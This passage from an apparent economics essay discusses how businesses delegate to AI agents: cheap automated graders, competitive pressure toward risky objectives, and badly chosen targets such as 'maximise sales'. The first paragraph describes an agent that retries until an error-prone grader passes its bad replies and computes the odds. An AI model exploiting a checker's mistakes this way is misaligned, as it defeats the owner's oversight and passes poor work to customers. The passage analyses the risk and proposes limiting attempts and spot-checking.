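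Cheaper checking should lead businesses to give agents fewer instructions and more bounded tasks and outcomes. Suppose a shop can have a customer reply checked by an automatic grader for 2p or by a person for 50p. With the grader, it could check all 3,000 daily replies for £60 instead of £1,500. But an agent that keeps trying until it passes will exploit the grader's mistakes, even if only by chance. If the grader wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad replies, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that produces only bad replies has a 65 per cent chance of getting one through within ten attempts. The shop's owner should therefore limit the number of attempts and read some of the replies that pass.

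Competition could make businesses choose riskier objectives than the theory recommends. If a rival lets its advertising agent write whatever sells, the shop may do the same before either sees the returns. Hadfield and Koh describe a related danger in bargaining. A firm can gain by making its agent less eager to agree, but if both sides do this, they may lose deals that would have helped both. Each firm's choice may be sensible given what the other does, so better information wouldn't necessarily prevent the loss.

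The predictions would also fail if businesses often misjudge what their measures leave out. "Maximise sales" is quicker to write than a set of duties, and the owner already has the sales figure. In the advertising example, that instruction would cost the shop £80 a day compared with maximising profit. She would probably notice this in her monthly accounts and change the target. If she gave the customer agent a similarly poor target, she might lose regular customers for a year before connecting their leaving with the agent's replies. Poor objectives are therefore likely to last longest where performance is hardest to measure.
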